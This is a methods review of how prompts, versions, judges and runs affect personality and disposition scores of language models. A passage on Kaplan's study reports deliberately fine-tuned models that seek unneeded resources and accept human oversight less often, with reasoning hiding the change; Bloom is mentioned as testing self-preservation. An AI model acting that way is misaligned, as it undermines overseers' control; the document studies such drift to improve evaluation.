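Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025), in *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models*, found that sampling temperature affected some personality questionnaire scores. They gave six small models 60 questions at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. As temperature rose, neuroticism scores fell (a correlation of −0.59) and extraversion scores rose (0.50). Agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness showed no significant trend.

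These correlations are difficult to apply to a comparison of models. Each model answered each question only once per temperature, so the study cannot separate the effect of temperature from random variation between answers. The temperatures tested extend well beyond those most people use, and Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou report that the answers became unstable above about 0.5. They also pooled the six models to estimate the trends, so the trends cannot show whether temperature affects every model equally. If it lowers every model's neuroticism by the same amount, the gaps between models stay the same.

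In *Persona Non Grata*, Guerra-Solano and Li (2026) crossed 41 assigned characters with four system-message formats, four question layouts and three temperatures. Question layout destabilised the results most, and temperature usually least. They scored accuracy on multiple-choice questions, so the order could be different for warmth or candour, where a randomly sampled opening can set the tone of a long reply.

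### Were the prompts too different?

Researchers can increase the variance due to prompts by writing unusually diverse ones. Haase and colleagues would have found a much smaller prompt share with paraphrases alone. In *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026), rewriting questionnaire items moved personality scores more than changing one line of a role-play instruction did, and the paper suggests that this was because the rewriting was the bigger change.

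Noël answers the objection by citing two earlier studies of evaluation awareness, each of which used a single framing. One found a positive correlation with model size and the other a negative one. Both values fall within the range of Noël's 36 framings, so Noël argues that the set covers current practice without going beyond it.

This reply is weaker than it looks. A correlation can only lie between −1 and +1, so almost any published value would fall inside the range of −0.99 to +0.94. Two values also can't show that researchers' framings typically differ as much as Noël's do, and the earlier studies tested different sets of models, which could explain part of their disagreement. The text of the framings, which Noël prints for the three cases above, is more persuasive evidence. An agent in the middle of a job and a private chat are both ordinary ways to describe deployment, and a researcher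 could have picked either. Noël accepts that the size of the framing component is still specific to this design.

The objection is strong against the model's share of the variance but weaker against a coefficient for comparing models, unless the unusual prompts also change how the models rank. If milder prompts had cut the prompt main effect in the plastic-bottle study to a tenth of its size, the model's share of the variance in originality would have risen from 41% to 61%, but the coefficient for comparing models with one prompt and one reply would have stayed at 0.64. If the milder prompts had also cut the interaction to a tenth, the coefficient would have risen to 0.78.

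Researchers can meet it better by taking their prompts from practice. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave personality questionnaires to 13 small open models. They crossed five assigned characters with five versions each of the task instruction, the questionnaire item, the answer symbols and the character description. They based the versions on published research, except for the character descriptions, which they reworded themselves.

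Answers to two prompts with the same meaning differed by an average of half a step to a full step on a five-point scale. For most models and items, the four kinds of rewording together explained more variation than the choice of character did. The instruction and the answer symbols, such as "1–5" or "A–E", contain no personality content but usually had the largest effects.

So prompts can have large effects without being outlandish, at least in models of up to 14 billion parameters. But Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that their figures depend on the variants they chose, and that the five characters may contain too little about personality to produce strong differences. They also read the probabilities of the answer symbols instead of having the models write answers. Hua and colleagues argued in 2025 that such scoring methods exaggerate sensitivity to prompts.

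Part of the objection still holds, because the prompt share depends on which prompts a study uses. It estimates something useful only if those prompts resemble the universe of generalization, which is much broader for the researcher in the warmth example than for the bank.

### Why the shares differ so much

The table lists the model's share next to the largest other source in each study.

| Study and score | Model | Largest other source |
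|---|---|---|
| Haase and colleagues, fluency | 51.3% | Runs, 33.7% |
| Haase and colleagues, originality | 40.9% | Prompt, 36.4% |
| Chang and colleagues, values | 21% | System message, with its interaction, 79% |
| Hung, ranking of outcomes | 2.7% | Runs, 31.1% |
| Noël, evaluation awareness | 0.8% | Mostly model × framing |
| *Stable Personas*, self-reported symptoms | 0.3% | Assigned character, 92.3% |

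The estimates differ partly because the studies divide the variance differently. Hung's 2.7% covers only the model × outcome component. Chang and colleagues analysed scores that already summarised many judgments, so they did not estimate run noise separately. Haase and colleagues analysed single replies, where run noise accounts for up to a third of the total variance.

The instructions also differ in how much they leave to the model. A system message that describes a person with severe symptoms nearly determines the answers to a symptom questionnaire, and most models comply. Telling a model to be the most creative person on the planet sets a goal without supplying any ideas, which may be why that prompt increased the differences between models. Either pattern could appear in a study of warmth. "Reply in one formal sentence" would probably make two versions look alike, while "be as supportive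 as you can" might expose a difference.

The results also depend on which models are compared, as they did when rival companies' models were added to the warmth comparison. In a secondary analysis of seven models from three families, Noël obtained a coefficient of 0.00002 for comparing families with a single framing. Adding three SmolLM2 models raised it to 0.640. All three have fewer than 2 billion parameters, so the new difference between families was partly a difference in size, and Noël declines to report 0.640 as a reliability. Shares of variance from studies that compare several developers' models may likewise not apply to successive versions of one developer's model.

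## What comparisons of successive versions show

Most of these shares come from comparisons between rival companies' models. Two successive releases in one product line may differ less, because they often share training data and an intended character. They may also respond more similarly to the same prompt, which would reduce both the error and the difference being measured.

In the warmth example's 20 × 5 design, halving the version component from 4 to 2 lowers the generalizability coefficient from 0.64 to 0.47. Halving all the interactions with version as well raises it to 0.59. If the interactions shrank faster than the version component, the coefficient could exceed the one for rival models. So an evaluator who borrows figures from a study of several developers' models can't tell whether they are too optimistic or too pessimistic for successive versions.

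Fewer studies compare versions directly, and several of those measure how harshly a model grades other people's work. Like warmth and candour, harshness is a disposition, and it is convenient to study because the model's own scores measure it, without a separate judge.

### Neighbouring versions as essay markers

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models mark 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The panel included five steps from an older model to a newer one by the same provider. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and tests before collecting data.

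If a new version marks no more harshly than the old one, the difference between their scores on an essay is as likely to be positive as negative. The test therefore flips the signs of these differences at random many times and records the largest average shift among the five steps each time. All five real shifts exceeded the 99th percentile of these maxima. The smallest was 19 points, and the largest was 133, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced Sonnet 4.5.

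These figures allow a rough check on whether neighbours differ less than strangers. The five shifts were +45, −133, −19, +125 and −71 points, where a minus sign means that the newer version was harsher. Their root mean square is 90 points. The variance component for models in the whole panel, which covers four providers, was 4,048. Two models drawn at random from a population with that variance would differ by √(2 × 4,048), which is also 90 points. On this measure, successive versions differed as much as unrelated models did. (Two large steps dominate the calculation, and nine of the 12 models belong to one of the five pairs, so the exact match is partly luck.)

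The random-sign test treats the essays as a sample but keeps the language and the marking instructions fixed. Sunkavalli also had 11 of the models mark 1,400 English essays from four exam tasks. The table gives the shifts in both languages as percentages of the score range.

| Step | Portuguese essays | English essays |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −13.3 | +3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −1.9 | −0.6 |
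| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +12.5 | +10.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −7.1 | −2.0 |

The change to Sonnet 4.6 produced the largest shift in Portuguese, towards harsher marking, but went the other way in English. Within English, Sonnet 4.6 was harsher than its predecessor on one task, almost the same on another and milder on the remaining two. The finding that it marks more harshly therefore holds for the Portuguese exam but not in general, however far the shift there exceeds chance. Language, essays and marking instructions all changed together, so the study can't show which of them caused the reversal.

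Prompt wording may explain some of the differences between versions. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the marking instructions, the models kept nearly the same order of harshness in Portuguese (a rank correlation of 0.89) but not in English (0.56). Temperature mattered much less. Changing it from 0.7 to 0 moved the average mark by no more than 9 points out of 1,000 for any model tested, which is small compared with most of the changes between successive versions but about half the size of the change between Opus versions. All the models ran on one cloud platform, so a shift may reflect changes in the software around a model as well as in the model itself.

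### Claude Opus as a peer reviewer

A much larger gap appears when models review research papers. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) gave 20 models submissions to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference, and the conference's official review form. Ratings on the form range from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance), and Guo counted a 3 or 4 as an acceptance. The models wrote all the reviews during the same eight days in November 2026, before the conference announced any decisions.

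Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, accepted 82% of the main sample, while Opus 5.5, released in September, accepted 12%. On the 22 papers with a usable review from both, the acceptance rate fell by 68 points, with 15 papers moving from acceptance to rejection and none moving the other way. Guo then registered a prediction and tested it on 183 randomly drawn submissions. The acceptance rate fell from 62% to 10%, with 95 papers moving from acceptance to rejection and again none moving the other way.

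Chance variation between runs can't explain this. When Guo ran each version a second time on the main sample, one paper crossed the threshold for Opus 4.6 and one for Opus 5.5.

Changes to the instructions did not close the gap either. The standard prompt tells the model not to inflate or deflate its scores. Guo removed this instruction in one test and replaced it with a stated acceptance rate of 30% in another. In a third test, Guo replaced the long system message of Claude Code, the client program, with "You are a helpful assistant."

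| Condition | Opus 4.6 accepts | Opus 5.5 accepts | Gap on shared papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt and client | 82% | 12% | −68 |
| Calibration sentence removed | 95% | 21% | −74 |
| 30% acceptance rate stated | 92% | 12% | −79 |
| One-line system message | 57% | 12% | −43 |

None of these changes moved either version's share by more than 25 points. The four gaps average 66 points with a standard deviation of 16, so the average is about four standard deviations from zero. In the warmth example, the gap averaged over prompts was only 1.2 times its standard deviation across system messages, so about one operator in eight would have found version B warmer. If other prompts and clients resemble these four, almost no conference would find Opus 5.5 the more lenient reviewer. Three deliberate edits to one prompt are not a random sample of what conferences might write, but they would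 have to be very unrepresentative for that conclusion to be wrong.

### One system message, two reactions

The last row of the table shows an interaction between version and system message. Opus 4.6 lost 25 points while all 24 of Opus 5.5's ratings stayed the same, so the gap between them shrank from 68 points to 43. If an evaluator had tested only one version, their conclusion about whether the system message matters would have depended on which one they chose.

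However, Opus 5.5 accepted only three of the 24 papers to begin with, so its acceptance rate had little room to fall. The drop from 82% to 57% is about 1.2 in log-odds, and the same drop from Opus 5.5's starting point would have left it accepting 4%, or one paper. The evidence for an interaction in log-odds is therefore only two papers that stayed accepted, and simply re-running Opus 5.5 had already changed one decision. The interaction is clear in percentage points, the scale a conference would notice.

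Another of Guo's experiments produced a clearer reversal. Guo stripped the scores and recommendations from reviews that both versions had written, then asked each version to rate the remaining critiques. Opus 5.5 was 17 points more lenient than Opus 4.6 when shown only the critique, but 14 points harsher when also shown the paper. Both figures come from the same 22 papers. So Opus 5.5 was harsher under every prompt Guo tried for writing a review, but not when rating an existing critique without the paper.

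The gap also depended on the papers, which is a version × scenario interaction. It was 44 points on a second batch of 57 submissions, but 14 points on 21 papers from the previous year's conference that neither version flagged as familiar. Opus 4.6 had accepted far fewer of the older papers, which left less room for a drop.

### One step at a time

Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 are four releases apart. The steps between them were uneven.

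| Step | Change in acceptance share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | −36 | −55 to −18 |
| Opus 4.7 to 4.8 | +8 | −8 to +25 |
| Opus 4.8 to 5 | −38 | −58 to −17 |
| Opus 5 to 5.5 | −4 | −21 to +8 |

In a sample of 24 papers, one paper changes the result by about 4 points. Comparing Opus 5 with Opus 5.5 would therefore have shown a gap no larger than a re-run can produce, whereas comparing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 would have shown one larger than any of the prompt effects. Guo compared 11 pairs of consecutive generations across the Claude, GPT and Gemini lines. Six showed falls of 25 to 71 points, and five showed changes of 12 points or less in either direction.

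Guo changed the prompt and the client only for the first and last versions in a line. It is unknown whether the small rise from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would also appear with a different prompt, and a prompt effect of 25 points on one version gives good reason to doubt it. The study also used a single review form and one reasoning-effort setting for most models in each family. In a check at lower effort, Opus 5.5 gave the same rating to 21 of 24 papers.

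An update can change the share of papers a model accepts a good deal while changing how it ranks them much less. Guo asked each model to place every paper in a percentile of all submissions. On 57 papers, the percentiles from Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 had a rank correlation of 0.73, although the shares accepted differed by 44 points. On the main sample, two runs of the same version correlated at 0.94 for Opus 4.6 and 0.87 for Opus 5.5.

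### A version step beside re-run noise

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, examined the ordering directly. Four judge models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, compared ten candidate models' answers with a fixed reference answer for each of the 500 prompts in Arena-Hard, a benchmark of user requests. Each judge repeated the whole task ten times at temperature zero. Ayyagari generated the candidates' answers once and reused them in every repetition, so only the judging could vary.

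The two Sonnet versions' final rankings of the ten candidates had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.78, which means they ordered about 5 of the 45 possible pairs differently. Between two runs of the same version, the correlation averaged 0.90 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.92 for Sonnet 4.6, or about 2 pairs ordered differently. The lowest correlation between two runs of any one judge was 0.69. By this measure, changing the version reordered roughly twice as many pairs as rerunning the same version did on average, but a rerun could reorder more pairs than the version change in the worst case.

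That comparison slightly understates how much less the versions agree than the re-runs do. The 0.78 compares rankings that each pool ten runs, which removes most of the run noise, whereas 0.90 and 0.92 compare single runs. Two single runs from different versions would probably agree less than 0.78. However, Ayyagari did not calculate how much the 0.78 might change with a new set of prompts, and it could change quite a lot. When the analysis allowed for new prompts, six or seven of the nine adjacent pairs in each judge's ranking were too close to separate, and the choice of prompts caused nearly all of that uncertainty.

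The judges also suggest that family resemblance is unreliable. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with its successor exactly as well as it agreed with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, at 0.78. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Haiku, from different developers, agreed better than either pair, at 0.87. (Ayyagari warns that a length limit cut off some of the candidates' longer answers, which judges may have treated differently.)

As in peer review, scores changed more visibly in level than in ranking. On MT-Bench, where the judge rates each answer from 1 to 10, Sonnet 4.5 gave an average of 8.33 and Sonnet 4.6 gave 7.64. Sonnet 4.6 also scored the Portuguese essays lower, but not most of the English ones. Noise between runs changed too, but not in a consistent direction. Sonnet 4.6 contradicted itself less often than Sonnet 4.5 on Arena-Hard and more often on MT-Bench.

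Ayyagari kept the judging instruction, temperature, platform and order of the answers fixed. The platform reported the same model version throughout, although a model's behaviour can change while its identifier stays the same. The study therefore shows how the difference between successive versions compares with variation between runs, but not how it compares with the effect of changing the wording or system message.

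### Two samples of an unchanged model

Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* and found large changes on several tasks. They also queried the same version again and reported disagreement rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this repeat comparison the closest published counterpart of a null test, which compares two samples from one unchanged model.

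Kaplan's own study comes closest to the character questions in the warmth example. It covers self-interest (whether a model declines resources or powers it does not need), acceptance of human oversight, and refusal of harmful requests. For each of the first two traits, Kaplan prepared 30 questions and six paraphrases of each question. The analysis resamples whole questions, keeping each question's paraphrases together.

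The null test compared two samples of the same model, across 40 model configurations and three traits. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 3 of the 120 comparisons, fewer than the six or so expected by chance. On self-interest, the two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points, so a gap of that size between versions would mean little if it came from a single pair of samples.

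Instead of waiting for a developer's update, Kaplan created versions with a known difference. Kaplan fine-tuned the same open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful. The baseline was a version trained only on correct answers, because fine-tuning on harmless material can change behaviour as well. (Llama 3.1 8B, the other model in the study, refused 19 points fewer harmful requests after training on correct advice alone.)

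Qwen can reason before it answers, and Kaplan tested it with this feature on and off. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often each version gave the non-self-interested answer.

| Share of harmful training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

At 75%, an evaluator who left reasoning on would have concluded that the two versions were practically the same, with an interval of −3.2 to +1.4 for the comparison. With reasoning off, the same weights differed by 30 points.

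A ceiling effect could explain some of this, but not most of it. The baseline version already gave the desired answer 97% of the time with reasoning on, against 88% with it off. With reasoning off, the log-odds fell by about 1.7. The same fall with reasoning on would have lowered the rate by about 12 percentage points, ten times what Kaplan observed. Unlike the system-message effect in Guo's study, this interaction remains on the log-odds scale.

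In a separate experiment at the 75% dose, allowing only 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the gap, cutting it from 21 points to 5. The effort setting therefore matters when versions differ in how much they reason by default.

Acceptance of oversight followed a similar but weaker pattern. With reasoning off, the version trained entirely on harmful answers accepted oversight 17 points less often than the baseline. With reasoning on, the rates were 86% and 89%, and Kaplan treats that difference as only suggestive.

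Averaging over traits can hide a change as effectively as reasoning does. In a preliminary run with reasoning on, Kaplan combined seven traits into one score, which fell by 2.6 points, well within the noise. One of those traits, self-interest, fell by about 18. Kaplan wrote new questions for the main study, where self-interest fell by 12. One would expect a smaller drop, because Kaplan had picked the trait for its large change in the preliminary run.

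Kaplan also split the noise by source in six comparisons on self-interest. The models' randomness accounted for 73% to 96% of the variability in single replies, and the scoring model accounted for 2% to 16%. The rest came from real differences between versions that varied by question. Asking more questions would have made the comparisons more precise, but better scoring would barely have helped.

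This is also the only comparison here that repeats the training. Two versions trained on entirely harmful data with different seeds showed drops of 12.1 and 12.4 points, so the training seed made little difference in that case. However, these small models were deliberately damaged, and nobody knows whether reasoning would mask the effects of a commercial update equally well. Kaplan used one temperature throughout and did not cross the versions with different system messages. Some of the reasoning-on versions also ran on different servers from their baseline, which could shift a result by up to 3 points.

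### Traits that depend on the judge

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) tracked 40 traits across several Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini releases. Each model answered the same 500 prompts, taken from real conversations. For each trait, a judge model compared the model's answer with GPT-4o's and picked the one that showed the trait more. Scores run from −1 to 1. A positive score means the model shows the trait more than GPT-4o does, and a score near zero means there is little difference or the trait seldom applies.

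Some traits hardly changed, such as raising ethical considerations, where all ten models scored between −0.06 and 0.11. Others changed abruptly, such as complimenting the user's question, which Gemini 2.5 Pro did far more than GPT-4o (0.55) and Gemini 3 Pro did about as much as GPT-4o (−0.03).

Findeis and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, then repeated the work with Claude Haiku 4.5 to test whether a judge favours models from its own family. The comparison of GPT-5-Chat with GPT-5.1-Chat, which belong to neither judge's family, shows why a second judge is useful.

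| Trait | Gemini as judge | Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Bold and italic text | 0.69 to −0.50 | 0.62 to −0.64 |
| Complimenting the user | 0.20 to −0.10 | 0.26 to −0.13 |
| Casual language | 0.12 to 0.03 | 0.09 to 0.63 |

Both judges found that the heavy formatting had disappeared in the newer version, but one found slightly less casual language and the other found much more. This is the version × judge interaction from the D study, and here it is large enough that the direction of the difference depends on the judge. Findeis and colleagues replaced casual language in their main chart for this reason. Warmth is probably more like casual language than bold text, because two careful readers could disagree about what counts as warm.

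The biggest gap in the study is between two models that were both called Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, one that Meta released publicly and an experimental one that competed on Chatbot Arena. On enthusiasm, the Arena version scored 0.95 against the public one, so the judge must have picked it in at least 95% of comparisons. Findeis and colleagues had to rely on published replies for the Arena version and could not control its settings, but settings alone are unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

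The comparison of releases used one reply per prompt and did not vary the system message. Every version received the same prompts, so the effects of the prompts cancel when versions are compared. The differences between versions still include random variation between runs and any reaction to an operator's instructions.

### What three repeated suites include

Error bars from repeated evaluations can seem to cover more sources of variation than they do. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source evaluation tool from Anthropic. The person running it specifies a behaviour, such as self-preservation. An evaluator model then invents scenarios, writes the system message and plays the user, and a judge model scores each conversation from 1 to 10. The result is the share of conversations that score 7 or more.

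Gupta and colleagues generated three suites of 100 conversations for every model and behaviour in their 16-model benchmark. The error bars show the standard deviation across the three suites. Each suite has new scenarios, system messages and conversations, so the bars combine variation from all of these with the judge's inconsistency, which is much more than re-running fixed prompts would capture.

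Error bars that show the standard deviation across three suites are easy to misread when comparing two versions. The standard deviation describes how much the suites differ from one another, not how uncertain their average is. If two versions have equal bars, the gap between their averages must be about 2.3 standard deviations to be significant at the 5% level, because three suites per version leave only four degrees of freedom. When the bars just clear each other, the gap is only about two standard deviations, which is not significant at that level.

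Each model also gets its own scenarios, so scenarios are nested within versions, and differences in their difficulty remain in the measured gap between versions. The tool can instead give every model identical single-turn prompts, which is better for comparing versions.

The bars don't include variation from the evaluator. Claude Opus 4.1 filled every role in the benchmark, and all three suites came from the same description and settings. Gupta and colleagues varied some of these settings in a separate study of whether four Claude models favour themselves when asked to judge. They measured agreement between the resulting rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when every ranking is the same. W was 0.66 when they changed the number of worked examples, 0.63 when they changed the length of the conversation, and 0.38 when they changed how much the evaluator reasoned.

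Sonnet 4.5 ranked as the least biased model under nearly all settings, but the order of Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 varied between them. Sonnet 4 was especially sensitive to the evaluator's reasoning.

### When the version gap has stood out

Differences between versions have been easiest to see in a model's general level, such as how harshly it marks or how much it formats. They have been largest between versions several releases apart or after a deliberate change of style. They have been hard to see between some consecutive versions, in how two versions rank the same items, and in scores near a ceiling. A large difference has not always carried over to a new setting, as the essay marks for Sonnet 4.6 show.

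The studies also differ in what they gave the gap a chance to be lost in.

| Study | Varied for both versions | Kept at one setting |
|---|---|---|
| Sunkavalli | Essays, runs, language with its marking instructions | Platform |
| Guo | Papers, two prompt changes, one system-message change | Review form, and effort in the main comparison |
| Ayyagari | Prompts, runs | Judging instruction, temperature, platform |
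| Kaplan | Questions, paraphrases, runs, reasoning | Temperature |
| Findeis and colleagues | Prompts, judge | One reply per prompt, no change of system message |
| Gupta and colleagues, main benchmark | Nothing shared: new scenarios for each model | Evaluator and judge model |

None of these comparisons crosses successive versions with a broad set of system messages. We therefore have no usable estimate for real releases of the version × system-message component, the largest error term in the warmth example. The closest evidence is Guo's single replacement, which changed the gap between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 by 25 points. A change of that size would not reverse a 68-point gap, but it could reverse the 4-point gap between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

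## Whether dependence on context is error or part of the character

When the gap between versions changes with context, the relative-error formula counts that change as error, and Hung and Noël treated the corresponding interactions the same way. Many personality psychologists would object, because they describe people partly by how each person responds to particular situations. For them, an interaction can be part of what makes one person different from another.

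Suppose version A scores 80 for warmth with distressed users and 40 with programmers, while version B scores 60 with both.

| Users | Version A | Version B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed | 80 | 60 | −20 |
| Programmers | 40 | 60 | +20 |
| Mean | 60 | 60 | 0 |

After the update, distressed users would get colder replies and programmers warmer ones, and both groups would notice. But the two versions have the same mean warmth, so an evaluator who reports only averages would conclude that the update left warmth unchanged. Version accounts for none of the variance in these four scores, while the interaction between version and context accounts for half of it.

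The argument for treating the interaction as error is that the overall gap between A and B depends on the mix of prompts. With three prompts from distressed users and one from a programmer, A averages 70 and looks warmer than B. With the opposite mix, A averages 50 and looks colder. This happens even if A's pattern is stable, so a real pattern can still be error in a claim about the average.

### Profiles and distributions

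In *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, Mischel and Shoda (1995) accept that averaging over situations is useful for many purposes. They compare it to climate records, which show that San Francisco is generally cooler than Los Angeles but can't explain why the weather changes from day to day. They object that averaging treats all of a person's variation across situations as noise, when some of it may be a lasting feature of that person.

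They tested this with observations of children aged 7 to 13 at a six-week summer camp. Observers spent an average of 167 hours on each child and recorded behaviour in five situations, such as being teased by another child or praised by an adult. The researchers standardised the scores within each situation, which removed any reaction that all the children shared. They then calculated each child's profile across the five situations twice, using separate sets of occasions. If only noise remained, the two profiles would be uncorrelated on average.

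The average correlation was 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly talk. One child was unusually aggressive when an adult gave a warning, and another when a peer approached in a friendly way. Mischel and Shoda call these if-then patterns a behavioural signature. The correlations are good evidence that such patterns exist, but they are modest for so many hours of observation, and at 0.19 most of the variation in a profile doesn't recur.

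A second account describes a person by the whole distribution of their behaviour. William Fleeson's *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (2004) summarised studies in which people rated their own behaviour several times a day. The typical person's behaviour varied more between occasions than average behaviour varied between people. But people's averages in one week correlated at about 0.9 with their averages in another, and people also differed reliably in how variable they were. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) studies agents built on language models, drawing on a related theory that treats a trait as a distribution shaped by goals and situations.

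Fleeson's findings challenge averaging but also support it, since a 0.9 correlation means that averages over many occasions describe people very well. A distribution, unlike a profile, doesn't show which score came from which context. A version C that scored 40 with distressed users and 80 with programmers would have the same mean and spread as version A but would be a poor choice for a helpline.

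On either account, only part of a reaction to context can be individual. Harry and Feng (2026), who study simulated populations in *Personas Are Not People*, separate the response to a situation that everyone shares from the response specific to one person. In the warmth example, the average of the two versions falls by 20 points between distressed users and programmers. Version A falls by 40, so half of its drop is specific to it, though with only two versions this estimate of the shared drop is very rough. Harry and Feng found almost no person-specific signal in any of the simulation systems they tested, so we can't assume that a language model has a signature just because people do.

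### Seventy-five million word ratings

The largest test for such signatures in language models is by Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*. They asked 10 open-weight models, with 14 to 235 billion parameters, to rate 107,083 words on 14 scales from psychological research. The scales cover qualities such as how exciting, concrete, funny or masculine a word is. Each model rated each word five times per scale at temperature 1, which gave about 74.9 million usable ratings. For each scale, they fitted this model:

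rating = grand mean + word + model + model × word + run noise

The word effect is the consensus among models about a word. The model effect is a model's general tendency to give high or low ratings, which Kriegmair and Wulff call bias. The model × word interaction, which they call idiosyncrasy, is the part of a model's view of a word that the other two effects don't account for.

On average, consensus accounted for 32.1% of the variance, idiosyncrasy for 16.9%, and bias and run noise together for the remaining 51%. The idiosyncratic share ranged from 4.8% for how positive or negative a word is to 34.0% for its association with men or women. Bias was unusually large on the morality scale, so the models differed in their average ratings as well as in how they rated particular words.

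Kriegmair and Wulff simulated 100 datasets without an interaction for each scale to check that the analysis wasn't creating the one they found. The share wrongly attributed to an interaction stayed below 0.033%. With over five million ratings per scale, even a trivial interaction would have passed this test, so the size of the share is more informative than its significance.

They also tested whether a model's idiosyncrasies on different scales are related. They predicted its deviations on one scale from its own deviations on the other 13, and then from other models' deviations on those 13. The share of variance predicted was 1.74 to 3.43 times as large, on average, when the predictors came from the same model. For raw ratings, the ratio was only 1.16 to 1.49. These ratios show that the patterns are specific to each model, but they don't measure how accurate the predictions are, since 4%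 against 2% gives the same ratio as 60% against 30%.

Response bias could still inflate the idiosyncratic share if some models use the ends of the scale more than others, because the model effect adds the same amount to every word and can't capture this. If the consensus ratings for two words are 2 and 8 and one model gives 1 and 9, the analysis counts both differences as idiosyncratic. This bias probably explains only a minority of the result. If the models stretched the consensus by factors with a standard deviation of 0.3, this would add about 3 percentage points (0.3² × 32.1%). If stretching were the only cause, other models' deviations would also have predicted as well as the model's own, but they did not.

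A bigger gap in the evidence is that each scale used one prompt template, except the positive-negative scale, which combined two questions. The model × word component therefore includes any reaction to a word that occurs only under that instruction. A model might rate "nurse" as strongly feminine under one wording and as neutral under a paraphrase, and five repetitions of the same prompt would not reveal the difference. The predictions across scales partly address this gap, because different scales had different instructions. But every template asked for a single number about an isolated word, and the five sensory scales shared one template with only the sense changed.

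Kriegmair and Wulff also leave open whether the patterns persist when words appear in context and whether they predict how a model behaves. A model that responds unusually to the word "funeral" may still treat a grieving user as other models do. The study also doesn't compare successive releases, so it can't show whether an update preserves a model's signature.

### Telling a pattern from a reaction to wording

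Wording alone can produce what looks like a situational pattern. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) gave models a scenario about insider trading and varied its surface features without changing the moral question. DeepSeek V3.1's violation rate varied by 49.5 percentage points across wordings. Each variant had 300 runs, so chance could explain only a few points of this. An evaluator who tested only one wording could have described the model as fairly trustworthy or fairly untrustworthy in that situation, depending on the wording.

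The remedy is to write several wordings for each scenario. Here are two invented sets of scores for version A, with four wordings of one distressed user's message and four of one programmer's. Each score is an average over many runs, and version B scores 60 on every prompt.

| Version A | Distressed user | Programmer |
|---|---|---|
| Stable pattern | 82, 78, 81, 79 | 38, 42, 41, 39 |
| Sensitive to wording | 98, 58, 96, 68 | 12, 72, 24, 52 |

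Both rows average 80 and 40, a difference of 40 points. In the first row, the standard error of that difference is about 1.3 points, so new wordings would almost certainly show the same pattern. In the second row, it is about 17 points, and the 95% interval runs from roughly −1 to 81. An evaluator who used only the second wording in each scenario would have seen 58 and 72, the opposite pattern.

For a profile over scenarios, then, version × scenario is the signal and version × wording is error. If the scenarios are the only ones of interest, the formula for a study with one system message and repeated runs is:

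```
score ~ version * scenario +
  (1 | scenario:wording) + (1 | version:scenario:wording)
```

The first line estimates the version gap in each scenario. The last term estimates how much that gap changes with wording and includes this in its standard error.

Measuring a profile calls for a different allocation of prompts than measuring an average does. The table uses the warmth components from the earlier split into scenarios and wordings, with five system messages and one run per cell. The version × system-message effect drops out of the profile because it adds the same amount to all of a version's scenarios.

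| Arrangement of 20 prompts | Coefficient for the overall mean | Coefficient for the profile |
|---|---|---|
| 20 scenarios, 1 wording each | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 5 scenarios, 4 wordings each | 0.52 | 0.57 |

The signal for the profile is the version × scenario variance, which is 7. With one wording, the error in each scenario is 2 + 10/5 + 4/5 + 50/5, or 14.8, so the coefficient is 7/21.8. With four wordings, the error is 2/4 + 10/5 + 4/20 + 50/20, or 5.2, so the coefficient is 7/12.2. The 10/5 term stays the same because it comes from the interaction of version, scenario and system message, which only more system messages can reduce.

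More scenarios make the average more reliable, while more wordings and runs per scenario make the profile more reliable. An evaluator with only the first arrangement's data also couldn't separate version × scenario from version × wording, and so couldn't check the 0.32.

An evaluator can also use the camp study's method by computing the gap between versions in each scenario from half of the wordings, then correlating this profile of gaps with the profile from the other half. The camp researchers could average this correlation over many children, but two versions give only one profile of gaps. A correlation over five scenarios is too imprecise to be useful, so this check needs many more scenarios.

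Several wordings of one message still describe only one distressed user. A claim about distressed users in general needs several scenarios, such as a lost job, a failed exam and a bereavement. Mischel and Shoda similarly argue that "woodworking class" is a poor unit for a profile because many different things happen there, whereas "an adult gives a warning" can happen anywhere. *Beyond Static Personas* (2026) found that different questions on the same topic produced similar activations in a model, which is some evidence that models group questions this way internally. The evidence is weak because the paper's method searches for the directions that best separate topics labelled in advance.

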